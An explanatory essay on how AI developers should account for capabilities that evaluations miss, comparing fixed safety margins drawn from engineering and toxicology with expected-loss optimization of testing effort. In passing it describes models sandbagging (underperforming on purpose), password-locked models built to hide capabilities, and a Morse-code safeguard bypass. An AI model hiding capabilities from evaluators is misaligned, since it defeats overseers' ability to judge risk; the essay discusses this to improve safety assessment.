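# Fixed Safety Margins or Expected-Loss Optimization in AI Capability Assessment

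## What testing can miss and the decision it feeds

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers of the most advanced models run these evaluations during training and before release to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. They use the results to decide whether to release the model, release it with stronger safeguards, or stop work on it until those safeguards exist. But a score reflects only what testers got the model to do in the time allowed, and the model may be capable of more.

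Two established methods, both older than AI, deal with what tests may have missed. Engineers and toxicologists add a fixed safety margin. Decision analysts keep testing only while they expect more testing to reduce the losses from wrong decisions by more than it costs. Both methods also apply to AI models.

### From a score to a decision

Most leading developers publish rules for acting on test results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the documents that twelve companies had published, working for SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. They want such documents to work as if-then rules: if a risk indicator reaches a set level, the company must have a matching level of protection in place, and should pause if it cannot.

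The "if" half takes work to establish. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, breaks an evaluation into four steps. The developer first picks a measure of harm, for instance the number of hidden flaws that a model plants in a company's code each month. Since nobody wants to observe the harm itself, the developer then builds a stand-in task that resembles it. Third, the developer tries to get the model's best performance on that task. Finally, the developer estimates what the result implies for the real harm.

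OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how one company uses test results to make decisions. It defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of danger. A capability threshold (T) is the level of capability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. Each new frontier model first goes through automated tests, and OpenAI sets in advance the score on each test that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results along with other evidence. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or order a deeper study with outside experts or laboratory work. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has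 worked out what those safeguards must be.

One OpenAI model, Astra, went through most of this sequence in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that any release could slip as a result. In further testing, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released Astra with stronger protections and reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, according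 to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, among the models that the company has held back to gain time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra more than three weeks before it had evidence that the model was over the threshold. If it had waited for a test score, the model would have spent those weeks under the older controls.

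### Elicitation and hidden headroom

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give. Testers reword their prompts, give the model tools, let it try many times, or fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). They also build scaffolds, which are software that feeds the model instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. The score a model reaches with the elicitation actually done is its measured capability (m). Hidden headroom (G, with mean g) is the amount by which the model's true capability exceeds that score. True capability is therefore m + G, and a model is over the threshold whenever m + G is at least T, even if m alone falls well short. Testers have under-elicited a model when its hidden headroom is large.

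A model's test score can depend heavily on elicitation. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five of the best open-source coding scaffolds, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 300 real software problems. The best scaffold solved 147 (49 percent), and the other four solved between 102 and 119. Pooled, their solutions covered 184 problems (61 percent), including 37 that the best scaffold missed. A tester who had used only the weakest scaffold would have reported a score of 34 percent for a model that could solve at least 61 percent.

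Some of the pooled gain may be luck, since a model's answers vary from run to run and five attempts will usually beat one. This matters less in a security assessment, because an attacker who can tell whether an attack has worked can also try five ways of mounting it. A larger limitation is that the test used ordinary coding problems and a model from 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much capability testing misses in other fields, such as biology, or in current models. The gap is not limited to one benchmark, though. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, found that better elicitation changed results far more than a newer version of the model did on certain tasks requiring many steps of independent action.

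Testers rarely learn how much they have missed, because they don't know the model's true capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) avoided this problem by using models whose capabilities had been deliberately hidden. Researchers trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then measured how much of the lost performance fine-tuning recovered without the password. They had to create such cases because few natural ones were known. The method doesn't measure how much a model would gain from tools or a better scaffold.

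Redwood Research lists several reasons why a model might do worse in a test than in use. Training that discourages harmful behavior can leave a model reluctant to attempt dangerous tasks, even in a version built to refuse nothing. A model may imitate how a person would do a task when a less human method would suit it better. It may also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) points out that fine-tuning on human demonstrations does not reliably fix these problems, because the demonstrated method may be a poor way for the model to do the task.

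### Why a score is a lower bound

A test score shows the least a model can do, not the most. Writing a working exploit once shows that the model can write one, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have given it the wrong tools, too little time or a clumsy prompt.

One exception is a model that saw the test questions during training, which can score above its real ability. OpenAI worried about this with Astra, which scored 100 percent on a public test of exploit writing, so it built a second test from 20 serious browser-engine flaws that had become known more recently. Without such contamination, extra elicitation can only raise the estimate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger budgets and repeated attempts but used a single simple scaffold, and it treats its scores as a conservative lower bound on what more computing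 at test time can achieve.

OpenAI tests its models at their most capable settings, using a version that almost never refuses and the best scaffolds available at the time. Even so, its *Preparedness Framework* treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse. OpenAI's reason is that scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving, so users can get more capability from an unchanged model. The headroom that matters for a release therefore includes gains from methods invented after the test.

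AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, accepts that evaluations give a lower bound but objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". The objection is fair, because a developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs grounds for believing that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, and even a carefully measured lower bound does not provide them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behavior. It cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release.

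Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer typically uses capability evaluations to argue that a model lacks the capability for serious misuse and so needs no special protections. In the simplest version of the argument, the company's own people tried to cause a harmless imitation of the damage and failed, so an outsider would fail too. The weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that a determined attacker may put in much more effort than the company did.

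Shah and colleagues see no clear boundary to the elicitation an evaluator could do, since one can always try another prompt or another month of fine-tuning, and they leave the right amount as an open question. For human attackers, Redwood Research suggests that the testing team should be more capable than the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, are probably more numerous and more skilled than the likely pool of lone terrorists. This standard fails for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, because no testing team can stand in for every researcher who will ever work on it. For a model that stays on the developer's own servers, Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests as methods improve.

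### Two errors and their costs

A developer who must act on an uncertain score can be wrong in two ways. In the table, a model is "dangerous" if its true capability reaches the threshold and "safe" if it does not.

| | Model is in fact safe (m + G below T) | Model is in fact dangerous (m + G at or above T) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer treats it as safe | Correct: ordinary release | Missed capability: cost L |
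| Developer treats it as dangerous | False alarm: cost K | Correct: safeguards or a halt |

L is the cost of treating a dangerous model as safe. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. L is smaller than the cost of such a catastrophe, because not every dangerous model released without safeguards causes one. If the chance of a $200 billion disaster were one in a hundred, L would be $2 billion.

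K is the loss from treating a safe model as dangerous. It includes delay, lost revenue, spending on unneeded safeguards, and the good the model would have done in the meantime. OpenAI's account of the Astra release gives some idea of these losses, although Astra was not a false alarm. The company warned that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. Such disruption brings added protection if a model is over the threshold, but if the model is under it, the disruption has no benefit and can weaken security by hindering defenders. The loss ratio (L/K) expresses how much worse it is to treat a dangerous model as safe than to treat a safe model as dangerous. Few people doubt that the ratio is well above one for the gravest dangers, but its size is a matter of judgment.

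### Two responses

The first response adds a safety margin M to the measured capability m and compares the sum with the threshold T. The developer treats the model as dangerous if m + M reaches T, even if m alone does not. Lowering the threshold by M has the same effect, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends sufficiently conservative thresholds in case fine-tuning has failed to bring out a hidden ability. The margin allows for capability that the tests may have missed. The developer can set its size before testing begins, based on convention or on how much scores have risen with better elicitation in the past. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number.

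The second response treats the amount of testing as a choice. Testing takes money and staff time and causes delay, and the amounts vary widely by type of test. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, contrasts quick automated tests, which often give limited insight, with slower studies that need human experts and provide stronger evidence. More effort lowers the chance that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. The expected loss from an unnoticed ability is the loss from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. The developer keeps testing as long as another round reduces that expected loss by more than the round costs. The optimal effort (e*) is the point at which another round would no longer do so.

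A margin changes the decision after testing ends, whereas optimization changes how much testing is done. Suppose that the coding scores from *ReCreate* measured something dangerous and that the threshold were 60 percent. A developer who ran only the best scaffold would get a score of 49. With a margin of 15 points, the adjusted score is 64, and the developer treats the model as dangerous without running another test. With a margin of 10 points, it is 59, and the model passes. A developer who optimizes would first consider whether the other four scaffolds are worth their cost. If they are, running them brings the pooled score to 61, which crosses the threshold without a margin.

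Testing that stops at e* still leaves some headroom, so the developer needs a rule for interpreting the final score. A developer who uses a margin still has to decide how hard the testers should try before applying it, because a 15-point margin covers much less of the remaining headroom after an afternoon of prompting than after three months of expert work.

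## Safety factors in engineering and uncertainty factors in toxicology

A developer who adds a margin to a test score has to decide how large it should be. Engineers have made that decision for more than 150 years and toxicologists for about 70. Both protect people by relying on tests of something else, such as steel samples or rats, and both know the results may mislead them. Their margins started as round numbers that experience seemed to support. Since then, both fields have worked out which uncertainties the margins cover, checked some of them against data, and learned when a smaller margin is enough.

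### The safety factor

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load its designers expect it to bear. If a crane's cable breaks at 100 kilonewtons and the heaviest load it will lift weighs 50 kilonewtons, the safety factor is 2. In practice, engineers start with the expected load, choose the factor, and order a cable that is strong enough. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge with a factor of 2, which by calculation can resist twice the largest load it will meet in use.

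Engineers multiply by a safety factor but add a safety margin. For the crane, a margin of 50 kilonewtons gives the same cable as a factor of 2, but the results differ at other loads. For a load of 80 kilonewtons, the factor requires a cable that holds 160, and the margin requires one that holds 130. A factor suits errors that grow with the quantity, such as steel that is ten percent weaker than its specification, while a margin suits errors that stay about the same size. Air traffic control uses a margin when it keeps aircraft a minimum distance apart. The M that an AI developer adds to the measured capability m is also a margin in this sense.

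Builders kept strength in reserve long before they used numerical safety factors. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) describes how ancient builders worked by trial and error, and how the novel shapes of Gothic churches often took several attempts before one stood up. The earliest use of "factor of safety" in the Oxford English Dictionary comes from an 1858 engineering manual by W. J. M. Rankine, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension. In the early twentieth century, British engineers also used 2.0 for the steel in reinforced concrete. In 1939 the British Standards Institution cut this to 1.6 for members in bending and 1.8 for members in direct tension, because the war had made steel scarce. Experience with the lower factors gave engineers evidence that calculations had not, and after the war they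 judged those factors reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both.

Standard accounts of structural mechanics, as Hansson reports them, give safety factors five things to cover:

- loads higher than the designers foresaw
- material worse than they foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for example in the design

Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with a probability distribution, so in theory they could calculate the reserve they need for it. But two distributions may fit a few dozen strength tests equally well, because the data are in the middle, and still differ widely in the tails, where failures happen. A safety factor lets engineers set a reserve without choosing between the distributions.

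Errors of theory, unknown ways of failing and human mistakes are harder still to handle, because nobody has a meaningful probability for them. Hansson points out that a calculation can hardly correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. He imagines a probabilistic analysis which finds that a ship will almost certainly never sink and that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per expected life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and a sinking without lifeboats would be a disaster. Lifeboats are a second safety barrier, but the same reasoning applies to extra strength.

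This is the best argument for a margin that does not depend on a calculation, and it applies directly to AI testing, where the worry is that testers have overlooked something. It supports having a reserve but does not settle its size. Hansson's argument would support lifeboats for half the passengers as well as for all of them, and a factor of 2 as well as a factor of 3. An arbitrary number can also reassure people too much. Elishakoff (2004), in *Safety Factors and Reliability*, warns that safety factors can create "a false feeling of security" and argues that they make much more sense when engineers treat them as statements about probability.

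### Partial factors

A single safety factor treats every source of error alike, although the weight of a concrete floor is much easier to predict than the strongest wind in fifty years. When probabilistic modeling became popular in the 1960s, engineers considered full probability calculations too complicated for daily use. As a compromise, they adopted partial factors, with a separate factor for each kind of load and each material. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, use partial factors.

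The engineer begins with cautious inputs called characteristic values. The characteristic strength of a material is the strength that 95 percent of samples should exceed. According to the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Reduced reinforcement through reduced material partial factors*, the standard procedure is then to divide this strength by 1.15 for reinforcing steel and 1.5 for concrete. Before comparing strength with load, the engineer also multiplies permanent loads by 1.35, and wind, snow and the weight of people and furniture by 1.5.

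Suppose a round steel bar must support a permanent load of 100 kilonewtons and a variable load of 60. The design load is 1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 60 = 225 kilonewtons. If the steel has a characteristic strength of 500 newtons per square millimeter, its design strength is 500 / 1.15, or about 435. The bar therefore needs a cross-section of about 518 square millimeters, or a diameter of about 26 millimeters. At its characteristic strength, the bar would hold 259 kilonewtons against an expected 160, a ratio of 1.62. This ratio is the equivalent of the old single safety factor, but it changes with the mix of loads. It would be 1.55 for a bar carrying only permanent load and 1.73 for one carrying only a variable load such as wind.

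### Calibrating a factor to a target

Engineers can set a partial factor by working backward from a tolerable probability of failure, expressed as a reliability index that rises as failure becomes less likely. In a conversion table by Taras (2021), an index of 3.09 corresponds to a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, 3.72 to 1 in 10,000, and 4.27 to 1 in 100,000. For a working life of fifty years, the Eurocodes target an index of 3.3 where failure would have low consequences, 3.8 where they would be medium (about 7 failures in 100,000), and 4.3 where they would be high.

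*Calibration of partial safety factors using FORM* (Jacinto, Santos and Neves, 2020) derives a safety factor for wind on a structure in the middle class.

1. The target index is 3.8 over fifty years.
2. The standards attribute part of the uncertainty to the load and part to the strength. The dominant load gets a weight of 0.7, so the wind has to account for 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66. On a normal curve, only 0.4 percent of outcomes lie more than 2.66 standard deviations above the average. The design wind load is therefore the load that the strongest wind in fifty years has a 0.4 percent chance of exceeding.
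3. A Gumbel distribution, a curve that engineers often use for yearly maximums, describes the wind. The standard deviation of the yearly maximum is 13 percent of its average. For the fifty-year maximum the figure falls to 9.3 percent.
4. On that curve, the load with a 0.4 percent chance of being exceeded is 1.36 times the average fifty-year maximum.
5. The Eurocodes' characteristic wind load has a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in any one year. On the same scale it equals 0.96.
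6. The factor is the design load divided by the characteristic load: 1.36 / 0.96 = 1.42.

This covers uncertainty about the wind but leaves out errors in the formulas that turn wind into forces on the structure. Jacinto and colleagues put the factor for those errors between 1.05 and 1.15 in most cases. Multiplying the two factors gives a total of 1.49 to 1.63, close to the 1.5 that engineers use.

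The result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. The table shows the factors Jacinto and colleagues calculate for a dominant load in the middle class when they change only the distribution and the amount of variation, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Assumed distribution | Variation 5% | Variation 15% | Variation 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
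| Lognormal | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Gumbel | 1.09 | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| Fréchet | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.64 |

When variation is small, the choice of probability distribution hardly matters. When variation is 30 percent, a designer who assumes a Fréchet distribution, which allows for more extreme values, adds a 64 percent reserve, while one who assumes a normal distribution adds 20 percent. A safety margin for AI models would have the same problem, because a developer who has seen only a few cases of hidden headroom cannot tell which distribution is right.

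Calibration also needs a target, and in principle the target builds an expected-loss calculation into the margin. In the simplest theory, which Vrouwenvelder (2014) sets out in *Reliability based structural design*, the best structure minimizes the cost of building plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure. The Eurocode targets rise with the consequences of failure. But they ignore the cost of making a structure safer, which should count under the theory, and the code does not state whether economics or human safety determined them. Vrouwenvelder calls this an unsolved problem among code makers.

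In practice the numbers come largely from experience. Teichgräber notes that code writers typically set the target at the average reliability of structures built under the existing rules. Jacinto and colleagues point out that the Eurocode factors rest mainly on a long building tradition. Elishakoff quotes a review by Roësset and Yao, according to which engineers chose American load factors to reproduce the results of earlier methods. So calibration mostly takes a level of safety that society already accepts and spreads it more evenly. For a defender of margins this is an advantage, since structures that stood for decades also withstood hazards nobody had modeled.

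### How well engineering factors perform

In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) tested the load factors of 1.35 and 1.5 on 810 design cases covering steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminum and foundations under different loads. The Eurocodes let each country choose among three versions of the rule for combining loads. The average reliability index was 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48, depending on the version, against a target of 3.8. But even under the version with the highest average, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which means a failure probability between about 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000 over fifty years.

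These probabilities come from models, and the actual failure record looks better than they suggest. Countries have applied the rules for about twenty years, and Köhler and colleagues know of no reported evidence that the rules have raised failure rates. One likely reason is that the standard formulas for loads and strengths are cautious, a reserve that Teichgräber calls hidden safety. Part of the success of safety factors therefore comes from other conservative choices. An AI developer who copied the size of an engineering factor without those choices would get less protection.

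A uniform factor also gives some structures more strength than they need and others too little. Köhler and colleagues recalculated the load factors to bring every case as close as possible to the target, which gave 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.60 for people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. Using four load factors instead of two reduced the standard deviation of the reliability index from 0.46 to 0.24, and the rules remained simple enough for everyday design.

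Better knowledge can justify a smaller factor. The revised Eurocode for concrete lets engineers adjust the material factor using the formula e^(0.8 × 3.8 × V), divided by a correction for any known bias, where V is the variation in strength. With no bias, a variation of 15 percent gives a factor of 1.58. If stricter quality control reduces the variation to 10 percent, the factor falls to 1.36. Laboratory tests can also show that a factor should be larger. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (Slobbe, 2022) compared formulas for the shear strength of concrete with experimental results and found the current Eurocode factor about 20 percent too low. The best value was 1.53 for the Eurocode formula, but only 1.36 for a formula that predicted the experiments more accurately.

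Shortcuts in the calculation can undo the benefit. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* (2026) used several methods to compute the reliability of a hypothetical member with a factor of 1.6. The simplified method in the new concrete code gave a reliability index of 4.29, while a full simulation gave 3.57. The simplified method's index implies a failure probability about twenty times lower than the simulation's. An engineer who trusted the simplified result might cut the factor too far.

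Turning a safety factor into a probability also has a drawback, since a calibrated factor covers only what the calculation includes. Vrouwenvelder notes that methods for analyzing human error have so far had little connection to reliability calculations, and that engineers rely on quality assurance to catch mistakes. Engineers also try to make structures robust against hazards they have forgotten or never imagined, so that local damage does not bring down the whole building. Human error and unknown failure modes are both on Hansson's list, and modern practice has partly moved them from the safety factor to these other tools. A developer who computes a margin from past elicitation gains would similarly need other tools for surprises that those gains never reflected.

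### From an animal study to a human limit

Toxicologists have to extrapolate further than engineers because they usually test one species to protect another. They give groups of animals different daily doses and look for harm. The highest dose at which they find no harm is the no-observed-adverse-effect level. They divide it by a set of uncertainty factors to get a daily dose that people should be able to take in without harm.

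In a hypothetical study, rats receive 0, 5, 20 or 80 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day. Only the rats on 80 develop liver damage, so the no-observed-adverse-effect level is 20. Dividing by the usual uncertainty factor of 100 gives a limit of 0.2 milligrams per kilogram per day, or 12 milligrams a day for an adult who weighs 60 kilograms.

The factor of 100 comes from Lehman and Fitzhugh, who in 1954 recommended dividing the highest harmless dose in animals by 100. A joint expert committee of the United Nations' food and health agencies adopted it for food additives in 1958. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, toxicologists later interpreted it as a factor of ten for the difference between animals and people, multiplied by a factor of ten for the differences among people. According to *Current practice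 and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered in chemical risk assessment*, the first factor assumes that people are up to ten times more sensitive than the test animals, and the second assumes that the most sensitive people are up to ten times more sensitive than the average person.

Toxicologists use larger factors when the study is weaker. As *New approach methodologies (NAMs) for the in vitro assessment of cleaning products* explains, the US Environmental Protection Agency considers an additional factor when even the lowest dose in the study caused harm, when the study was too short, or when important types of study are missing. If the rats in the example had also shown liver damage at 5 milligrams, the agency would have had no harmless dose to start from and would have divided by more than 100.

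AI evaluation has no established equivalent, although the idea transfers easily. A developer could add one margin for a short elicitation effort and another for a test that only loosely resembles the real danger. The total margin would then depend on how thorough the testing was.

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency to apply an additional tenfold margin for infants and children when it sets pesticide limits, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. With this factor, the limit for the invented chemical drops to 0.02 milligrams per kilogram per day, or 0.3 milligrams a day for a child who weighs 15 kilograms. European guidance is more flexible. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* reports that the European Chemicals Agency and its Swedish counterpart recommend a factor of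 up to ten where the animal data do not properly address effects on children. The American rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the smaller margin, and a regulator who doubted an AI company's elicitation could put the same burden on the company.

### Replacing a default with data

Each factor of ten covers differences in both toxicokinetics and toxicodynamics. Toxicokinetics describes how much of a chemical the body absorbs, how it breaks the chemical down, and how fast it gets rid of it. Toxicodynamics describes what the chemical does to an organ once it gets there. The World Health Organization divides the animal-to-human factor into 4.0 (10^0.6) for toxicokinetics and 2.5 (10^0.4) for toxicodynamics, which multiply to ten. It divides the person-to-person factor equally, into two factors of about 3.2.

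The split lets toxicologists replace part of a default with a value based on measurements and keep the rest. The new value is called a chemical-specific adjustment factor. Suppose blood tests show that the same dose of the invented chemical leads to a level in people 1.5 times that in rats. The 4.0 becomes 1.5, the animal-to-human factor becomes 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, and the total falls from 100 to 37.5. Data can also raise the factor, as the last row of the table shows.

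| Evidence on the invented chemical | Total factor | Limit (mg per kg per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults only | 100 | 0.20 |
| Defaults plus the tenfold factor for children | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Blood level in people 1.5 times that in rats | 37.5 | 0.53 |
| Blood level in people 6 times that in rats | 150 | 0.13 |

The European Food Safety Authority has used this approach for several food additives, including phosphates, sulphites and silicon dioxide. For substances that build up in the body, its scientists can compare the accumulated amounts in animals and people, so they no longer need the animal-to-human factor for toxicokinetics. The European Chemicals Agency adjusts the animal-to-human factor for body size, because small animals generally process chemicals faster for their weight. The usual scaling rule gives about 4 for a rat and 7 for a mouse. Multiplying these by 2.5 for toxicodynamics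 gives 10 for rats and 17.5 for mice, so a uniform factor of 10 offers less protection when the evidence comes from mice.

Without data on the particular chemical, the default factor of 100 stays in place. *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides* reports that a working group of the European Food Safety Authority kept the factor when it assessed the combined effect of pesticide residues on the development of the skull and face, because it had no information that cast doubt on it. A default is supposed to work this way, so that nobody has to reargue it in every case and a company cannot lower it just by expressing confidence in its product. But a default can also stay in use for decades without anyone having shown that it suits the chemical at hand.

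### How often a hundred is enough

Nobody can judge whether a factor of ten is enough without specifying how many people the limit should protect. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015) makes this part of the method. It distinguishes the response of an individual from that of a population, defines effects of equal severity across species, and separates uncertainty from real differences among people. The World Health Organization offers a spreadsheet that approximates this calculation. The user chooses the size of the effect and the share of people who may experience it, and the spreadsheet returns a range for the corresponding dose. The lower end of that range can serve as the limit.

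*Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* applied the spreadsheet to HFPO-DA, a chemical used to make fluoropolymers, to find the dose at which 1 percent of people would reach an effect of the chosen size. The calculation replaced the factor of ten for differences between people with a range of 2.24 to 41.88. It used a range of 8.02 to 15.21 for differences in body size between the test animals and people, and 0.33 to 3 for any other difference between the species. The starting dose was also a range, from 0.20 to 0.53 milligrams per kilogram per day. The resulting limit was 0.0005 milligrams, half the 0.001 from the conventional method.

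These ranges can also be used to check the factors of ten. The World Health Organization's method treats each range as the middle 90 percent of a lognormal distribution. The median factor needed to protect all but the most sensitive 1 percent of people is then 9.7, and a factor of ten has about a 51 percent chance of being large enough. When the animal-to-human differences for this study are included, the total factor needed has a median of 106 and a 90 percent range of roughly 17 to 680. On these figures, a factor of 100 is a fair estimate of the typical need, but it is too small about half the time.

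The actual outcome is better than that sounds, because toxicologists also start from a cautious dose. By the same distributions, the conventional limit of 0.001 milligrams for HFPO-DA has a roughly 80 percent chance of being low enough. A limit with 95 percent confidence has to be about half as high. A stricter goal, such as protecting all but one person in 10,000, would require an even larger factor. The calculation covers one chemical and one set of animal data, so the 80 percent does not apply to chemicals in general. But the calculation does show that the factors of ten, which many people take for worst-case assumptions, can be closer to averages.

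The Environmental Protection Agency has yet to write a probabilistic method into its rules, even though several of its scientists have published a case study that uses one. For HFPO-DA, the probabilistic method and simple division give results that differ by only a factor of two, which is small when the person-to-person range alone spans a factor of nearly 19. A regulator can reasonably prefer the division, which anyone can check by hand, when the results are this close.

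### What the analogy needs

Safety factors and uncertainty factors became trusted under conditions that AI testing does not yet meet, most obviously a long record. Structural engineers can learn from centuries of collapses and can load a beam in a laboratory until it breaks. Toxicologists can compare many chemicals. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that a default factor should cover a chosen share of the variation among chemicals, and that it should be larger when the amount of variation is uncertain.

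For AI models, the equivalent record would list many models with their first test scores and the best scores anyone later got from them. Few such pairs exist. The coding comparison in *ReCreate* covers a single model, and the password-locked models are artificial. A small record calls for a larger margin. Suppose the gains from better elicitation are normally distributed, with an estimated average of 10 points and standard deviation of 6. To cover 95 percent of new models, a developer who has seen 100 models needs a margin of about 20 points. One who has seen only five needs about 24, because the estimates of the average and standard deviation are less reliable. Both margins assume that the next model resembles the previous ones. A chemical tested in 1960 is as toxic today as it was then, but a new model may respond to tools and fine-tuning in ways that older models did not.

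A safety margin also depends on the tested quantity staying stable. Engineers know that corrosion and fatigue will weaken a cable, so they inspect it. Better scaffolds keep increasing what users can get an AI model to do, so a margin that was large enough on the day of release may be too small a year later.

Structural engineers mostly leave deliberate attacks out of their calculations, but AI capability assessment is made harder by people who misuse a model and by models that underperform on purpose. Vrouwenvelder describes vandalism and terrorist attacks as extremely difficult to model, because the attacker generally wants the load to exceed the resistance. Ordinary wind loads involve no such intent, and laboratory animals do not deliberately conceal toxic effects. Dangerous use of an AI model will often be deliberate, so this problem is central for AI developers.

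Engineers measure loads in newtons and toxicologists measure doses in milligrams per kilogram. Twice the load or a tenth of the dose means the same thing in every case, so a factor can carry over from one beam or chemical to another. Factors do not work this way on test percentages, since doubling a score of 60 percent gives an impossible 120. Adding points can also push a score past 100, and the same number of points can represent very different amounts of ability. Moving from 34 to 49 percent may require a better scaffold, while moving from 85 to 100 may require solving the few problems that nearly everyone fails. The same hidden ability could add 15 points on a hard test and 2 points on one that the model has almost mastered. A margin in points therefore applies to only one test, and a developer who changes the test has to set it again.

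## Margins in AI companies' policies and the EU Code of Practice

In 2023, Anthropic stated its margin as a ratio of effective compute, a unit that, unlike test points, does not change from one test to the next. It set the ratio at six and kept it for almost thirteen months. Since then, companies and regulators have kept the idea of a margin for AI capability but have not specified its size.

### The sixfold buffer

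In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. It placed its models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model at level 3 would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before any model needed stronger safeguards than those in place.

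To keep that promise, the company had to notice when a model was approaching a threshold. Serious tests took too much time and effort to run continuously, so Anthropic decided to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. A developer who doubles the computing power and adopts a method that gets twice as much out of each unit has raised effective compute fourfold and is due to test again. Anthropic aimed to design the tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six short of the level it worried about, a gap it called a safety buffer.

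The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests because a model can barely pass one test and then keep growing in effective compute until the next.

| Buffer | Tests trigger from | Model narrowly passes at | Next test comes at | Position at that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 100 | 99 | 396 | A third below the threshold |
| 4x | 150 | 149 | 596 | Practically at the threshold |
| 3x | 200 | 199 | 796 | A third above the threshold |

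With a buffer of six, the model can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 after the test that catches it. Anthropic wanted that reserve so that training could continue while the evaluators worked. In practice the reserve also had to cover any capabilities the evaluators failed to elicit and any gains from better fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic planned to check for those gains every three months. It expected that more dangerous levels might need a larger buffer or tests at every doubling, which would have raised the reserve to a factor of three with the same buffer.

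A buffer expressed as a factor in effective compute converts to the margin M on a test score if scores rise steadily with compute. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, so the buffer is worth about 13 points if each doubling adds 5 points to the score, and about 26 if each adds 10. The unit is the same for every test, but applying it to a particular test requires knowing how quickly scores on that test rise. Nobody has measured that rate for a capability that no model has yet shown.

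### From six to a pass mark

In 2023, the only tests Anthropic had specified in detail were for autonomy. It listed five example tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as adding an administration page to a piece of web software. A model could spend up to about $1,000 on each attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that developers could probably get a model that succeeds a tenth of the time to succeed much more often. The test triggered if the model passed at least half of the tasks, or three of the five.

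Both choices make the test more cautious. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of its tries at every task has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.9^10), which gives it a 77 percent chance of passing three or more of the five tasks. With a single try per task, the same model would trigger the test less than 1 percent of the time. A weaker model that succeeds on 5 percent of its tries would still trigger the test about a third of the time under Anthropic's rule. These figures assume that the tries are independent, which they rarely are, since a model that misunderstands a task will often do so on every try.

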